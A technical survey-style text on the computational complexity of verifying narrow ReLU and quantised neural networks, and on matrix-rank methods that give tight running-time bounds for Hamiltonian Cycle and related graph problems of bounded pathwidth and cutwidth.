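A verifier has to consider every real number between 0 and 1, but almost none of these is a valid encoding, and the clause network can give a wrong answer on those that aren't. Take the formula with one variable and the two clauses (y₁) and (not y₁), which has no solution. The valid encodings are 1/4 and 3/4, and both give a non-zero output. But at x = 3/8 the network reads the digit 1 and accepts the first clause. Step 3 then changes x to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the network reads the digit 3, accepts the second clause too, and wrongly outputs 0.

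The network therefore has to detect inputs that are not valid encodings. Bournez and colleagues do this by applying a single function F repeatedly:

- if the first base-4 digit of x is 1, F(x) = 4x − 1
- if it is 3, F(x) = 4x − 3, and this formula also applies at x = 1
- if it is 0 or 2, F(x) = 1.

F removes the first digit of a number if that digit is valid, and sends the number to 1 if it is invalid. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. The only zeros of F are 1/4 and 3/4. Applying F n times gives 0 exactly at the 2^n valid encodings of length n. For n = 2, the input 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while 3/8 goes to 1/2 and then to 1. The valid encodings form a fractal pattern in which each one splits into two when n increases by 1, so applying a single function n times can recognise exponentially many points.

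F jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, so no ReLU network can compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace the jumps with steep ramps on [1/4 − ε, 1/4] and [3/4 − ε, 3/4]. A width-2 network can compute the resulting function F_ε. The n-fold iterate of F_ε is still 0 at every valid encoding, so it has at least 2^n zeros. This shows how many pieces a width-2 network can have.

The ramps also create spurious zeros. For n = 2 and ε = 1/20, F_ε(0.2375) = 1/4 and F_ε(1/4) = 0, although 0.2375 is not a valid encoding. Similarly, F_ε(0.2125) = 3/4 and F_ε(3/4) = 0. Both inputs lie just below 1/4, which is a valid encoding for one variable but not for two. In general, every spurious zero lies within ε of an encoding with fewer than n digits, because it can arise only if some application of F_ε lands on a ramp.

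### Repairing the spurious zeros

The complete network works in four stages:

1. Apply F_ε to x n times and keep the result, p₁, in its own register until the end.
2. Read n digits of x with lead and shift, and write them into a new number.
3. Check all clauses on the new number.
4. Output the number of false clauses plus p₁.

The second stage turns a short encoding into a full one. Once the valid digits run out, shift returns 0, which lead reads as the digit 1. So for n = 2 the input 1/4 becomes 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, which assigns true to both variables. The spurious zeros 0.2375 and 0.2125 also become exactly 5/16. Near 3/4 the repair is only approximate. The spurious zero 0.7375 becomes 0.7875 instead of 13/16 = 0.8125.

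The later stages can magnify this error, so ε has to be tiny. Bournez and colleagues show that the second stage multiplies a difference between two inputs by at most 2n, the clause checks by at most 4^(2mn), and the final count by at most 4^(m²+1). (Their proof allows a factor of 16 for each digit read, although p can change 32 times as fast as x. The bound 4^(2mn) still holds for mn ≥ 2, because x itself changes by a factor of at most 4 each time.) They set

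ε = 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)),

which limits the total error in the output to 1/16.

If the formula has no solution, the output is always at least 1/2. If p₁ is at least 1/2, so is the output. If p₁ is smaller and no application of F_ε lands on a ramp, the first n digits of x are all 1 or 3. The second stage then produces a valid encoding, so at least one clause is false. If p₁ is smaller and some application lands on a ramp, x lies within ε of a shorter encoding, and the count of false clauses is at least 1 − 1/16. If the formula has a solution, the encoding of that solution gives an output of 0.

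Subtracting the output from 1/4 therefore gives a network of width 4 that is positive somewhere on [0,1] exactly when the formula has a solution. The input need not be restricted to [0,1], because two extra layers can first clamp any real x to that interval by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

The hardness proof needs weights with very many digits. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, writing down ε takes about 481,000 binary digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for the values of 26 variables. The proof therefore relies on exact arithmetic and does not apply to networks whose numbers have only a few bits.

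### The widths that remain open

For inputs anywhere in [0,1], the complexity of verification is unknown at widths 2 and 3. If inputs must be valid encodings, only width 2 is open. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that verification is NP-hard at width 2.

A width-3 network has no free neuron to carry p₁ through the clause checks. Bournez and colleagues report that one alternative, using p₁ as the starting value of p, fails for some inputs that contain the digit 2.

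It is also unknown whether the results on counting and majority extend to all of [0,1], because one assignment can then correspond to several zeros. In the example with n = 2 and ε = 1/20, the inputs 0.2125, 0.2375 and 5/16 all lead to the assignment in which both variables are true. If that assignment satisfies the formula, the network has at least three zeros for it.

### How the time depends on depth

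NP-completeness does not determine how fast the running time must grow with the number L of hidden layers. The lower bounds below are derived here and are not from the literature.

The upper bound comes from listing the linear regions, which are intervals if the network has one input. At width 4 there are at most 5^L intervals, and for any constant width, listing the regions takes 2^(O(L)) · poly(N) time.

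For the lower bound, sparsification lets us assume that m = O(n), so the width-4 network has L = O(mn) = O(n²) layers. A verifier that ran in 2^(o(√L)) · poly(N) time would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) time, which ETH rules out. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is a safer basis because it assumes less than ETH and is compatible with the algorithms reported to refute ETH. It rules out a verifier that runs in 2^(L^(1/2 − δ)) time for any constant δ > 0.

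With 10,000 layers, 2^(√L) is about 10^30, while 2^L is more than 10^3000. This gap arises because the network rereads all n variables for every clause. A network with one more neuron per layer can avoid this repetition.

The idea is to use registers as stacks. Replacing S by (S + a)/4 puts the digit a on top of the stack S, and lead and shift take the top digit off again. The first two stages, which compute p₁ and repair the input, stay the same. The clause checks then work like this:

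1. Go through the assignment once. For each variable, put one copy of its digit on a stack for every literal in which the variable occurs. This gives at most 3m digits.
2. Sort the copies into the order in which the clauses need them. In each pass, move the digits one by one onto two other stacks, and then move the contents of both back onto the first. We know the required order when we build the network, so we can fix in advance where each digit goes. This is a radix sort, and it takes about log₂(3m) passes.
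3. Take off the digits of each clause in turn, add up the values of its literals, and add max(0, 1 − this sum) to a counter of false clauses.

Five neurons per layer are enough for both the sorting stage and the last stage. The sorting stage uses three for stacks, one for intermediate results and one for p₁. The last stage uses one each for a stack, the sum for the current clause, the counter, intermediate results and p₁. Each layer magnifies errors by at most a constant factor, so a suitable ε still has a polynomial number of digits.

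This network has only O(m log m) layers. Verification at width 5 therefore cannot be done in 2^(o(L/log L)) time if ETH holds, or in 2^(L^(1 − δ)) time for any constant δ > 0 if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds. Listing the intervals is close to optimal at width 5. At width 4, the best exponent is between about √L and L.

### Applying the same network repeatedly

A network that controls a machine runs at every time step, and each output affects the next input. Verifying such a system requires checking what happens after many steps. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a simple version of this problem. A network of width 4 has four inputs and four outputs, all between 0 and 1, and its outputs become its next inputs. They ask whether any starting point in a given box ever leads to a point in another box.

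They prove that such networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer program can. The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and has finitely many states. The first register stores the tape to the left of the machine's position, with the nearest symbol as the first digit. The second stores the state followed by the tape to the right, and the third holds intermediate results. When the machine moves, one of the first two registers loses a digit and the other gains one.

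The fourth register detects invalid inputs. The fractal gadget checks a fixed number n of digits in advance, but a computation may read any number of digits. The network therefore checks only the current first digits before each simulated step. It computes an error that is 0 if these digits are all 1 or 3 and the stored state is valid, and positive otherwise. The fourth register keeps the largest error so far, so once positive, it never returns to 0. If the first register starts at 1/8, its first digit is 0 and the error is 1/2. The target box requires the fourth register to be 0, so the network can never reach it from this starting point.

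If a fixed network has to work for an unlimited number of steps, its simulation must be exact on valid encodings. Each move of the tape multiplies a difference between two inputs by 4, so an error grows by a factor of 4^k in k steps.

How hard the question is depends on the limit T on the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity at width 4 |
|---|---|
| T, written as T tally marks | NP-complete |
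| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

If the number of steps is written in tally marks, the instance is at least as long as that number, so a program can simulate all the steps in polynomial time. We can then also write the steps out as one deep network of width 4, which gives a second proof that ordinary verification is NP-complete at that width.

A limit of a billion steps takes only 30 digits to write in binary. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time, and it contains problems that provably need exponential time to solve. Deciding reachability within T steps therefore takes at least 2^(N^c) time in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. This bound needs no unproved assumption, unlike the bounds for ordinary networks, but it does not carry over to them because writing out the steps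 would make the network exponentially larger.

Without a limit, no algorithm can answer the question for every instance. This holds even if the network is fixed in advance and the starting box is a single point, because one network can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program stored on its tape.

These results concern networks that magnify small differences at every step. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm believe, but have not proved, that the problem becomes easier if the network never increases the distance between two points, as some designs for repeated networks require.

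### Other activation functions

The same paper extends NP-hardness from ReLU to smooth activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid function and GELU. For many of these, exact verification involves equations with exponentials, and whether an algorithm can always solve such equations depends on unproved conjectures. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes" if some output lies within δ of the target set, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. In between, either answer is acceptable.

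This version is NP-complete at width 6. Four neurons carry the registers, and two more approximate the ReLU function. A smooth neuron can carry a number almost unchanged because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval. For example, tanh(0.01 · x)/0.01 is 0.99997 at x = 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller factor can reduce the error as much as necessary.

A proof of hardness with a tolerance needs a clear gap between the network's outputs in the "yes" and "no" cases. *Iterated Narrow Networks* asserts such a gap for its own network without a detailed proof. The fractal construction gives a ReLU network of width 4 whose output reaches 0 if the formula has a solution and is at least 1/2 everywhere if it doesn't, so deciding between these cases remains NP-hard with a tolerance of δ = 1/8.

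## How do matrix ranks fix the running time of graph problems of bounded width?

The bounds for narrow networks leave a wide range of possible running times, but for some graph problems researchers have found the exact base of the exponential. The best example is Hamiltonian Cycle, which asks whether a graph has a cycle that visits every vertex exactly once. On graphs of pathwidth p, the best known algorithm takes about (2 + √2)^p ≈ 3.41^p steps. The √2 comes from the rank of a matrix, and the same matrix yields a matching lower bound.

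### What an algorithm has to store

A path decomposition of a graph is a sequence of sets of vertices, called bags. The two ends of every edge must occur together in some bag, and the bags that contain a given vertex must be consecutive. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the graph's pathwidth, pw, is the smallest width among its path decompositions. A path with vertices 1, 2, 3, … has the bags {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on, so its pathwidth is 1. A grid with r rows and at least r columns has pathwidth r.

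Every bag is a separator, because no edge joins a vertex found only in earlier bags to one found only in later bags. An algorithm can therefore go through the bags in order and treat two partial solutions as the same if they look alike from the current bag. This method is called dynamic programming.

In Independent Set, the task is to choose as many vertices as possible with no two joined by an edge. The algorithm only needs to record which vertices of the bag it has chosen, which gives about 2^pw cases. In Dominating Set, a vertex of the bag is either chosen, next to a chosen vertex, or still without a chosen neighbour, which gives about 3^pw cases. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh proved in 2011 that neither base can be smaller if SETH holds.

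Hamiltonian Cycle requires more information. Within the processed part of the graph, a tour consists of separate paths. The algorithm has to record whether each vertex of the bag has 0, 1 or 2 tour edges so far. Vertices with 1 are the ends of paths, and the algorithm also has to record which ends belong to the same path. If the paths connect a to b and c to d, the rest of the tour can connect a to c and b to d, which gives a single cycle, but not a to b and c to d, which gives two.

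The number of ways to pair up t ends is (t − 1)(t − 3)···3·1. This is 3 for four ends, 15 for six and 654,729,075 for twenty. A bag of k vertices has k^Θ(k) pairings, and researchers long thought an algorithm had to distinguish all of them.

### The matchings connectivity matrix

The matchings connectivity matrix has one row and one column for every pairing of t ends. A row stands for the connections made so far and a column for those that the rest of the tour makes. The entry is 1 if the two pairings together form a single cycle and 0 otherwise. For four ends, the matrix is:

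| | ab, cd | ac, bd | ad, bc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ab, cd** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **ac, bd** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **ad, bc** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. Over the real numbers, this matrix has determinant 2, so its rank is 3. Over GF(2), the number system with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, the third row is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2.

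An algorithm that has found partial solutions with all three pairings can therefore discard one of them. If a completion forms a single cycle with the third pairing, its entry in the third row is 1. Exactly one of the two entries above it is then also 1, so the completion also forms a single cycle with one of the first two pairings. For any number of ends, if a row is the sum of other rows over GF(2), every completion of its pairing also completes the pairing of at least one of those rows. So an algorithm never needs to keep more pairings than the rank of the matrix.

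Cygan, Kratsch and Nederlof (2012) proved in *Fast Hamiltonicity checking via bases of perfect matchings* that the rank over GF(2) is exactly 2^(t/2−1). For twenty ends (t = 20), the rank is 512, while there are more than 654 million pairings.

They give an explicit basis, a set of rows from which sums over GF(2) produce all the others. Number the ends from 0 to t − 1 and divide them into the groups 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | … | t − 1. The basis consists of the pairings that only connect ends from neighbouring groups. For t = 6 there are four:

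- A = 01, 23, 45
- B = 01, 24, 35
- C = 02, 13, 45
- D = 02, 14, 35

Two pairings fit if together they form a single cycle. Within the basis, A fits only D, and B fits only C. For every t, each basis pairing has exactly one such partner in the basis.

We can describe any other pairing by the basis pairings that it fits. For example, M = 05, 14, 23 fits B and C, while N = 03, 12, 45 fits B and D. M and N fit each other if an odd number of basis pairings fit M and have partners that fit N. Here only C counts, because its partner is B, so M and N fit. Their union is the cycle 0–5–4–1–2–3–0. If we compare M with itself, both B and C count, so M does not fit itself. This is correct because M repeated gives three separate pairs. Cygan and colleagues prove that this rule works for all pairings. Four bits are therefore enough to describe any of the 15 pairings of six ends.

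### From the rank to the running time

An earlier algorithm by the same three researchers and Hans Bodlaender used the rank by discarding redundant partial solutions. Finding the redundant ones requires computing a row basis of a very large matrix, which makes the algorithm slower than one would expect from the rank alone. The algorithm by Cygan and colleagues avoids this step because it stores one bit for each basis pairing instead of individual partial solutions. The bit records whether the number of partial solutions that fit the pairing is even or odd.

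We can now count the bits needed for a bag of k vertices. If i of them are path ends, there are C(k, i) ways to choose the ends. Each of the other k − i vertices has either 0 or 2 tour edges, which gives 2^(k−i) possibilities, and the pairings of the ends require 2^(i/2−1) bits. The total is at most

Σ C(k, i) · 2^(k−i) · (√2)^i = (2 + √2)^k,

by the binomial theorem. For a bag of 30 vertices, storing every pairing separately gives about 7.5 × 10^19 cases, while the basis needs about 2.5 × 10^15 bits.

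The running time matches this count only if the algorithm can update the bits quickly. A new edge between u and v changes which ends are connected, and the bits do not show the individual pairings. The algorithm therefore swaps neighbouring ends, at most t² times, until u and v come last, which makes the edge easy to add. Each swap changes the basis, but every new bit is the sum of at most three old ones.

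Parity is also not enough to tell whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, because a graph with two has an even number, just like a graph with none. The algorithm therefore gives each edge a random weight between 1 and twice the number of edges, and counts the cycles of each total weight separately. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, then with probability at least 1/2 exactly one cycle has the smallest weight, and the count for that weight is odd. The algorithm never reports a cycle that doesn't exist, and repeating it makes the chance of missing one as small as we want.

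### Packing a formula into a separator

Cygan and colleagues also proved that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can achieve a base smaller than 2 + √2. Their reduction turns a formula with n variables into a graph whose pathwidth is as small as possible relative to n. The lower bound is stronger when a separator needs fewer vertices to represent an assignment.

The graph is laid out like a table, with one row for each block of γ variables, where γ is a large constant, and one column for each clause. Each row contains a group of β vertices per column, plus one more group at the end. The way the tour passes through a group represents an assignment to the block's variables, so each group needs at least 2^γ states. If we allow only basis pairings, β vertices have about (2 + √2)^β states. Each vertex therefore carries log₂(2 + √2) ≈ 1.77 bits, and β is about γ/1.77.

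The assignment has to stay the same from one column to the next. A gadget between each two neighbouring groups permits one set of tour edges for each state. These edges give the left group the degrees and pairing of the state, and give the right group the complementary degrees, with 0 and 2 exchanged, and the partner of the pairing. Every vertex must end up with two tour edges, so the next gadget has to use the original degrees. Its pairing must also fit the partner, because any other pairing would close a smaller cycle. The original pairing is the only one in the basis that fits, so the next gadget has to repeat the state.

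Without unique partners, the tour could switch to another assignment halfway along a row, satisfying some clauses with one assignment and the rest with another.

Each clause has its own gadget, which a Hamiltonian cycle can visit only by a detour from a row whose assignment makes the clause true. The cycle has to visit every vertex, so one exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

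A separator contains one group from each row and a constant number of other vertices. The pathwidth is therefore about n/1.77 for large γ, or about 565 for 1,000 variables. An algorithm that runs in 3.4^pw time would solve satisfiability in about 1.995^n time, which would contradict SETH.

The reduction works for clauses of any length, and longer clauses do not increase the number of rows or the size of the groups. The bound therefore also follows from the assumption that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2^n time. This matters because SETH is probably false. The algorithm and the rank do not depend on any assumption.

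### Counting cycles

The best known algorithm for counting Hamiltonian cycles takes about 6^pw time, and the reduction above cannot show that this is optimal. A set of pairings with unique partners forms a permutation submatrix, in which every row and column contains a single 1. Such a submatrix has full rank over every number system, so it can't have more than 2^(t/2−1) rows, the rank of the whole matrix over GF(2). So no other choice of such pairings could raise the bound above 2 + √2.

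Curticapean, Lindzey and Nederlof (2017), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Counting Hamiltonian Cycles via Matrix Rank*, found a reduction that needs only a matrix of large rank. It works with any set of states whose submatrix is invertible, even if each state fits many others. They attach several completions to a separator and choose weights for them, some negative, so that the contributions of all states cancel except the one they want to detect.

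The matrix for four ends is a small example. Its inverse has −1/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 everywhere else. To detect the pairing ab, cd, we attach all three completions, with weights −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2:

| Pairing so far | Completion ab, cd (−1/2) | Completion ac, bd (1/2) | Completion ad, bc (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab, cd | does not fit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| ac, bd | −1/2 | does not fit | 1/2 | 0 |
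| ad, bc | −1/2 | 1/2 | does not fit | 0 |

Only the first pairing contributes to the weighted number of cycles. This does not help in deciding whether a cycle exists, because a cycle exists whether its contribution is positive or negative. The technique therefore gives a lower bound for counting but not for Hamiltonian Cycle itself. The example with three pairings fails over GF(2), where 1/2 does not exist and the matrix has no inverse. The technique still works there with only the first two pairings, because their 2 × 2 submatrix is invertible.

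Curticapean and colleagues prove that if the rank for k ends grows like r^k, then under SETH no algorithm counts Hamiltonian cycles in (2 + r − ε)^pw time for any ε > 0. The 2 again comes from the vertices with 0 or 2 tour edges. The remaining task was to find r for the real numbers.

Renumbering the ends leaves the matrix essentially unchanged, so representation theory, the study of such symmetries, can split the calculation of its rank into independent parts. Adding up the provably non-zero parts gives a lower bound on the rank of roughly the product of two consecutive Catalan numbers, which is 4^k divided by a polynomial in k. The upper bound is the same up to polynomial factors, so r = 4. Under SETH, counting therefore takes about 6^pw time, and the known algorithm is optimal.

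The difference between 4 and √2 matters for algorithms on bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between them. These graphs have pathwidth at most n/2, so a counting algorithm whose running time is exponential in the pathwidth, with a base below 4, would count their Hamiltonian cycles in less than 2^n time. The lower bound rules out this approach if SETH holds.

The time needed to count cycles modulo a prime depends on the prime. For 2, the algorithm of Cygan and colleagues gives a base of about 3.41. For every other prime, Curticapean and colleagues show that the base must be at least 3.97, and for primes from 5 to 13 at least 4.15. They computed the ranks of small matrices and then combined copies of them. For example, the determinant of the 945 × 945 matrix for ten ends has only 2 and 3 as prime factors, so the matrix has full rank modulo every prime from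 5 onwards. Combining copies of it shows that the rank for k ends modulo these primes grows at least like 945^(k/10), or about 1.98^k.

All these counting bounds start from k-SAT formulas with at most one solution. The assumption about clauses of unlimited length doesn't directly support them, so they are less secure than the bound for Hamiltonian Cycle.

### Counting edges instead of vertices

Cutwidth measures separators by their number of edges. The cutwidth of a graph, ctw, is the smallest k for which the vertices can be arranged on a line so that at most k edges cross each gap between consecutive vertices. It is never less than the pathwidth and can be much greater. A star with 100 leaves has pathwidth 1 but cutwidth 50, because the best arrangement puts the centre in the middle, with 50 leaves on each side.

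An algorithm that takes (2 + √2)^pw time therefore also takes at most (2 + √2)^ctw time. Bojikian, Chekan and Kratsch (2025) proved in *Tight Bounds for some Classical Problems Parameterized by Cutwidth* that, under SETH, the optimal base for Hamiltonian Cycle is smaller for cutwidth, at 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. For the lower bound, they modified the construction of Cygan and colleagues so that few edges, not just few vertices, separate its parts.

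A count explains this base when the k edges crossing a gap share no endpoints. Each edge is either in the tour or not, and the edges in the tour must be paired up. The same sum as before, with one possibility instead of two for everything that is not a path end, gives (1 + √2)^k.

Cygan and colleagues had already obtained the base 1 + √2 for graphs in which every vertex has at most three edges. If the algorithm has added at most one edge of a vertex, that vertex can't have two tour edges yet. If it has added two or more, the vertex must have at least one tour edge, because at most one more edge can be added. So at any time, a vertex can have only two of the three possible numbers of tour edges (zero, one or two). Such graphs have pathwidth at most about n/6, so the algorithm takes roughly (1 + √2)^(n/6), or 1.1583^n, steps.

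Cutwidth does not lower the base for every problem. Bojikian and colleagues list the following optimal bases under SETH:

| Problem | Base for pathwidth | Base for cutwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Cycle | 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Triangle Packing | 2 | ∛3 ≈ 1.44 |
| Max Cut | 2 | 2 |
| Induced Matching | 3 | 3 |

Triangle Packing is the problem of finding as many triangles as possible that share no vertices. The cube root arises because the hardest separators consist of three-edge paths, each of which can be in three relevant states, so three edges multiply the number of cases by 3.

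The optimal base for Hamiltonian Cycle is still unknown for treewidth, which compares a graph with a tree instead of a path. Two processed parts of the graph can meet at one bag, so the algorithm has to combine three pairings, one from each part and one for the rest of the tour. *Kronecker scaling of tensors with applications to arithmetic circuits and algorithms* (2025) relates the running time to the rank of a three-dimensional version of the matchings connectivity matrix. The rank of such an array is much harder to determine than that of a matrix.

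### A weaker assumption than SETH

Many lower bounds for graph problems of small pathwidth follow from an assumption weaker than SETH. Michael Lampis proposed this assumption, called pw-SETH, in *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024). Under pw-SETH, no algorithm can decide a 3-SAT formula, given with a path decomposition of its primal graph of width pw, in (2 − ε)^pw time, up to polynomial factors, for any ε > 0. The primal graph has the variables as its vertices and an edge between any two that occur in the same clause.

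SETH implies pw-SETH because we can split long clauses. We can replace (a or b or c or d) by (a or b or h) and (not h or c or d), where h is a new variable, and repeat this until every clause is short. If we put all n original variables in every bag, each bag needs only a few of the new variables, so the pathwidth is at most n plus a constant. An algorithm that refutes pw-SETH would therefore decide the original formula faster than 2^n. This works for clauses of any length, so pw-SETH also follows from the assumption about clauses of unlimited length.

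Lampis gave further support for pw-SETH by showing that it holds if deciding whether a Boolean circuit can output 1 takes about 2^n time, even for circuits whose depth is at most a small fraction of n. Circuits can express more than k-SAT formulas, so it should be harder to find a fast algorithm for them. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH (2025)* derives the treewidth version, an even weaker assumption, from the hardness of k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

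For some problems, the lower bound is equivalent to pw-SETH. An algorithm for Independent Set with a base below 2 exists exactly when pw-SETH is false, and the same holds for Dominating Set with a base below 3. No weaker assumption can therefore imply these lower bounds. For Hamiltonian Cycle, Lampis suspects that such an equivalence is "at least currently out of reach". He expects equivalences mainly for problems whose best algorithm is simple dynamic programming, but the algorithm for Hamiltonian Cycle also needs the matrix rank.

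Newer lower bounds often start from pw-SETH directly. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) studies whether a game on a graph, with α strategies per player, has a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If the maximum out-degree is 2k − 1, the optimal base is α^k under pw-SETH. The reduction, another example of dense packing, shrinks the pathwidth of the original problem by a factor of k, up to an additive constant, so each vertex of a separator carries as much information as k variables.

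The algorithms reported to refute ETH do not by themselves refute pw-SETH, because their running time depends on the total number of variables, which can be far greater than the pathwidth. On a formula with pw² variables, they are slower than the standard 2^pw algorithm. But nobody has ruled out adapting their ideas to formulas of small pathwidth, so this is only limited reassurance that pw-SETH holds.

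The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot replace pw-SETH here. As Brunner and colleagues note, bounds based on it can't distinguish running times whose exponents differ by a logarithmic factor, let alone running times with bases of 3.41 and 3.40.

### Can an algorithm avoid the algebra?

The rank-based algorithms rely on cancellation over GF(2), where 1 + 1 = 0. This makes them hard to extend to the Traveling Salesperson Problem, which asks for the shortest Hamiltonian cycle. Deterministic algorithms solve it in 2^(O(pw)) time, up to polynomial factors, but they must compute row bases of large matrices, and their running times have a larger exponential base than the best known for Hamiltonian Cycle. A purely combinatorial method might avoid computing row bases. It might also help solve the Traveling Salesperson Problem in less than 2^n time on general graphs, which is a long-standing goal.

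Kluk and Nederlof (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Pure Dynamic Programming for Connectivity Problems on Graphs*, give evidence that ordinary dynamic programming is not enough. They study tropical circuits, which model any dynamic programming algorithm that starts from the edge lengths and only adds two numbers or takes the smaller of two. For every k, there is a graph of pathwidth at most k, with a number of vertices polynomial in k, on which every tropical circuit for the Traveling Salesperson Problem needs at least 2^(Ω(k log log k)) gates. The exponent grows faster than k, so these circuits cannot match the algebraic algorithms.

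The proof uses a version of the matchings connectivity matrix for bipartite graphs, and counts the rectangles needed to cover its 1s rather than measuring its rank. A rectangle is a set of rows and a set of columns with a 1 wherever a chosen row meets a chosen column, and a circuit that never subtracts has to cover the 1s with such rectangles. In 1995, Ran Raz and Boris Spieker proved that this matrix needs a very large number of rectangles, even though its rank is small. The two measures already differ slightly in the matrix for four ends, which has rank 2 over GF(2) but needs three rectangles to cover its six 1s.

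This lower bound requires no unproved assumption, so the reported refutation of ETH does not affect it. But it applies only to tropical circuits, not to every combinatorial algorithm. Kluk and Nederlof prove the same bound for finding the cheapest directed spanning tree, which other methods do in polynomial time. Standard dynamic programming uses k^(O(k)) gates, up to a factor for the size of the graph, which is still more than their lower bound. For Independent Set, they show that tropical circuits need Ω(2^k) gates on some graphs of pathwidth at most k. The simple 2^pw algorithm, which uses no algebra, is therefore close to the best possible with tropical circuits for that problem.

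## Do the width bounds for graphs carry over to neural networks?

The exact bases for graph problems come from separators. Every hidden layer of a neural network is also a separator, because later layers depend on the input only through that layer's outputs. We can also treat the network as a graph, with neurons as vertices and connections as edges, and sweep through it with bags that each contain two neighbouring layers. If no hidden layer has more than w neurons, such a bag has at most 2w vertices.

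In *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026) use these bags to show that a network with at least one hidden layer has treewidth at most 2w. They put each input neuron in a separate bag with the first hidden layer, and each output neuron in a separate bag with the last hidden layer. Placing all these bags in a row gives a path decomposition, so the pathwidth is at most 2w − 1. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and hidden layers of ten neurons has pathwidth at most 19.

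This suggests that exact verification might take c^w time for some constant c whose value we can determine exactly, as for Hamiltonian Cycle. No published paper appears to prove such a bound for verification or to apply the rank method to it. Froese and colleagues bound the running time in terms of the number of inputs, and Bournez and colleagues prove NP-hardness at a constant width but don't determine how the running time grows with w. The derivations below are therefore not from the literature, except where we cite a source.

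### One-bit activations

The analogy works best if every input and every hidden neuron has the value 0 or 1. A layer of w neurons then has at most 2^w states. A verifier can list the states that the first hidden layer can reach, compute the next layer's state from each, delete duplicates, and repeat this for each layer up to the output. If the network has d ≤ w inputs, the verifier can find the first list by trying all 2^d inputs, and the whole procedure takes 2^w · poly(N) time.

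For the lower bound, we turn a formula with n variables into a network of width n + 2. In each layer, n neurons copy the variables, one neuron c tests a clause, and one neuron r records whether all clauses so far are true. For the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), two consecutive layers look like this:

| Neurons | Layer that tests the clause | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| copies | x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
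| c | max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) | test of the next clause |
| r | result for the earlier clauses | max(0, r − c) |

As in the standard reduction, c is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 1, 0), c is 1 and r falls from 1 to 0, where it stays. For (1, 1, 0), c is 0 and r doesn't change. A formula with m clauses needs m + 1 hidden layers, and the output r − 1/2 is positive exactly when the input satisfies the formula.

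A verifier running in (2 − ε)^w · poly(N) time would therefore decide k-SAT in (2 − ε)^n time, up to polynomial factors, and contradict SETH. The neuron c works for clauses of any length, so the same bound follows from the assumption about clauses of unlimited length. So the base 2 is optimal for one-bit networks with d ≤ w.

However, this network has w − 2 inputs, so the bound could equally be a bound in d. When d ≤ w, listing the states has no better worst-case guarantee than trying every input, although it saves time if many inputs lead to the same state.

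### More bits per neuron

If each neuron holds a b-bit integer, a layer of width w has up to 2^(bw) states. Ten neurons with eight bits each have up to about 1.2 × 10^24 states. The exponent bw is again the right one for the running time, because a network can store b variables in one neuron.

To read a variable, the network takes the first binary digit t of the stored integer y and moves it to the end:

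- t = max(0, y − 2^(b−1) + 1) − max(0, y − 2^(b−1))
- new y = 2y − (2^b − 1)·t

With b = 4 and y = 13, or 1101 in binary, t is 6 − 5 = 1 and the new y is 26 − 15 = 11, or 1011. After b such steps, y returns to its original value. The network reads all variables once for every clause, lowers c from 1 to 0 when it finds a true literal, and updates r as before. It needs n/b neurons for the variables, two to compute t, and one each for c and r.

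If b is small compared with n, then bw = n + 4b is close to n, so a verifier running in 2^((1−ε)bw) · poly(N) time would again contradict the assumption about clauses of unlimited length. For quantised networks, the counterpart of pathwidth is therefore the number of bits in a layer rather than the number of neurons.

If b = n, one neuron stores the whole assignment and the network has width 5. This is the integer version of the digit encoding for narrow networks with real inputs, but it needs no gadget to detect invalid inputs because every n-bit integer encodes an assignment. In exact rational arithmetic, b has no fixed limit, so width alone doesn't limit the number of states.

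### What rounding does to the complexity class

The packing argument uses exact integers, while computers usually round. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, classify verification for both fixed-point and floating-point numbers. They state it as the question whether some allowed input gives an output of a specified kind, and distinguish three types of network:

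- rational networks, which compute exactly
- quantised networks, whose weights the user has already stored in the number format that the network computes with
- dynamically quantised networks, which come with exact rational weights and a separate instruction about the number format.

The specification can consist of linear inequalities or of bit-vector formulas, which combine individual bits with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a bit-vector formula can require an input to be odd, which no set of linear inequalities can do.

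| Network | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | not considered |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

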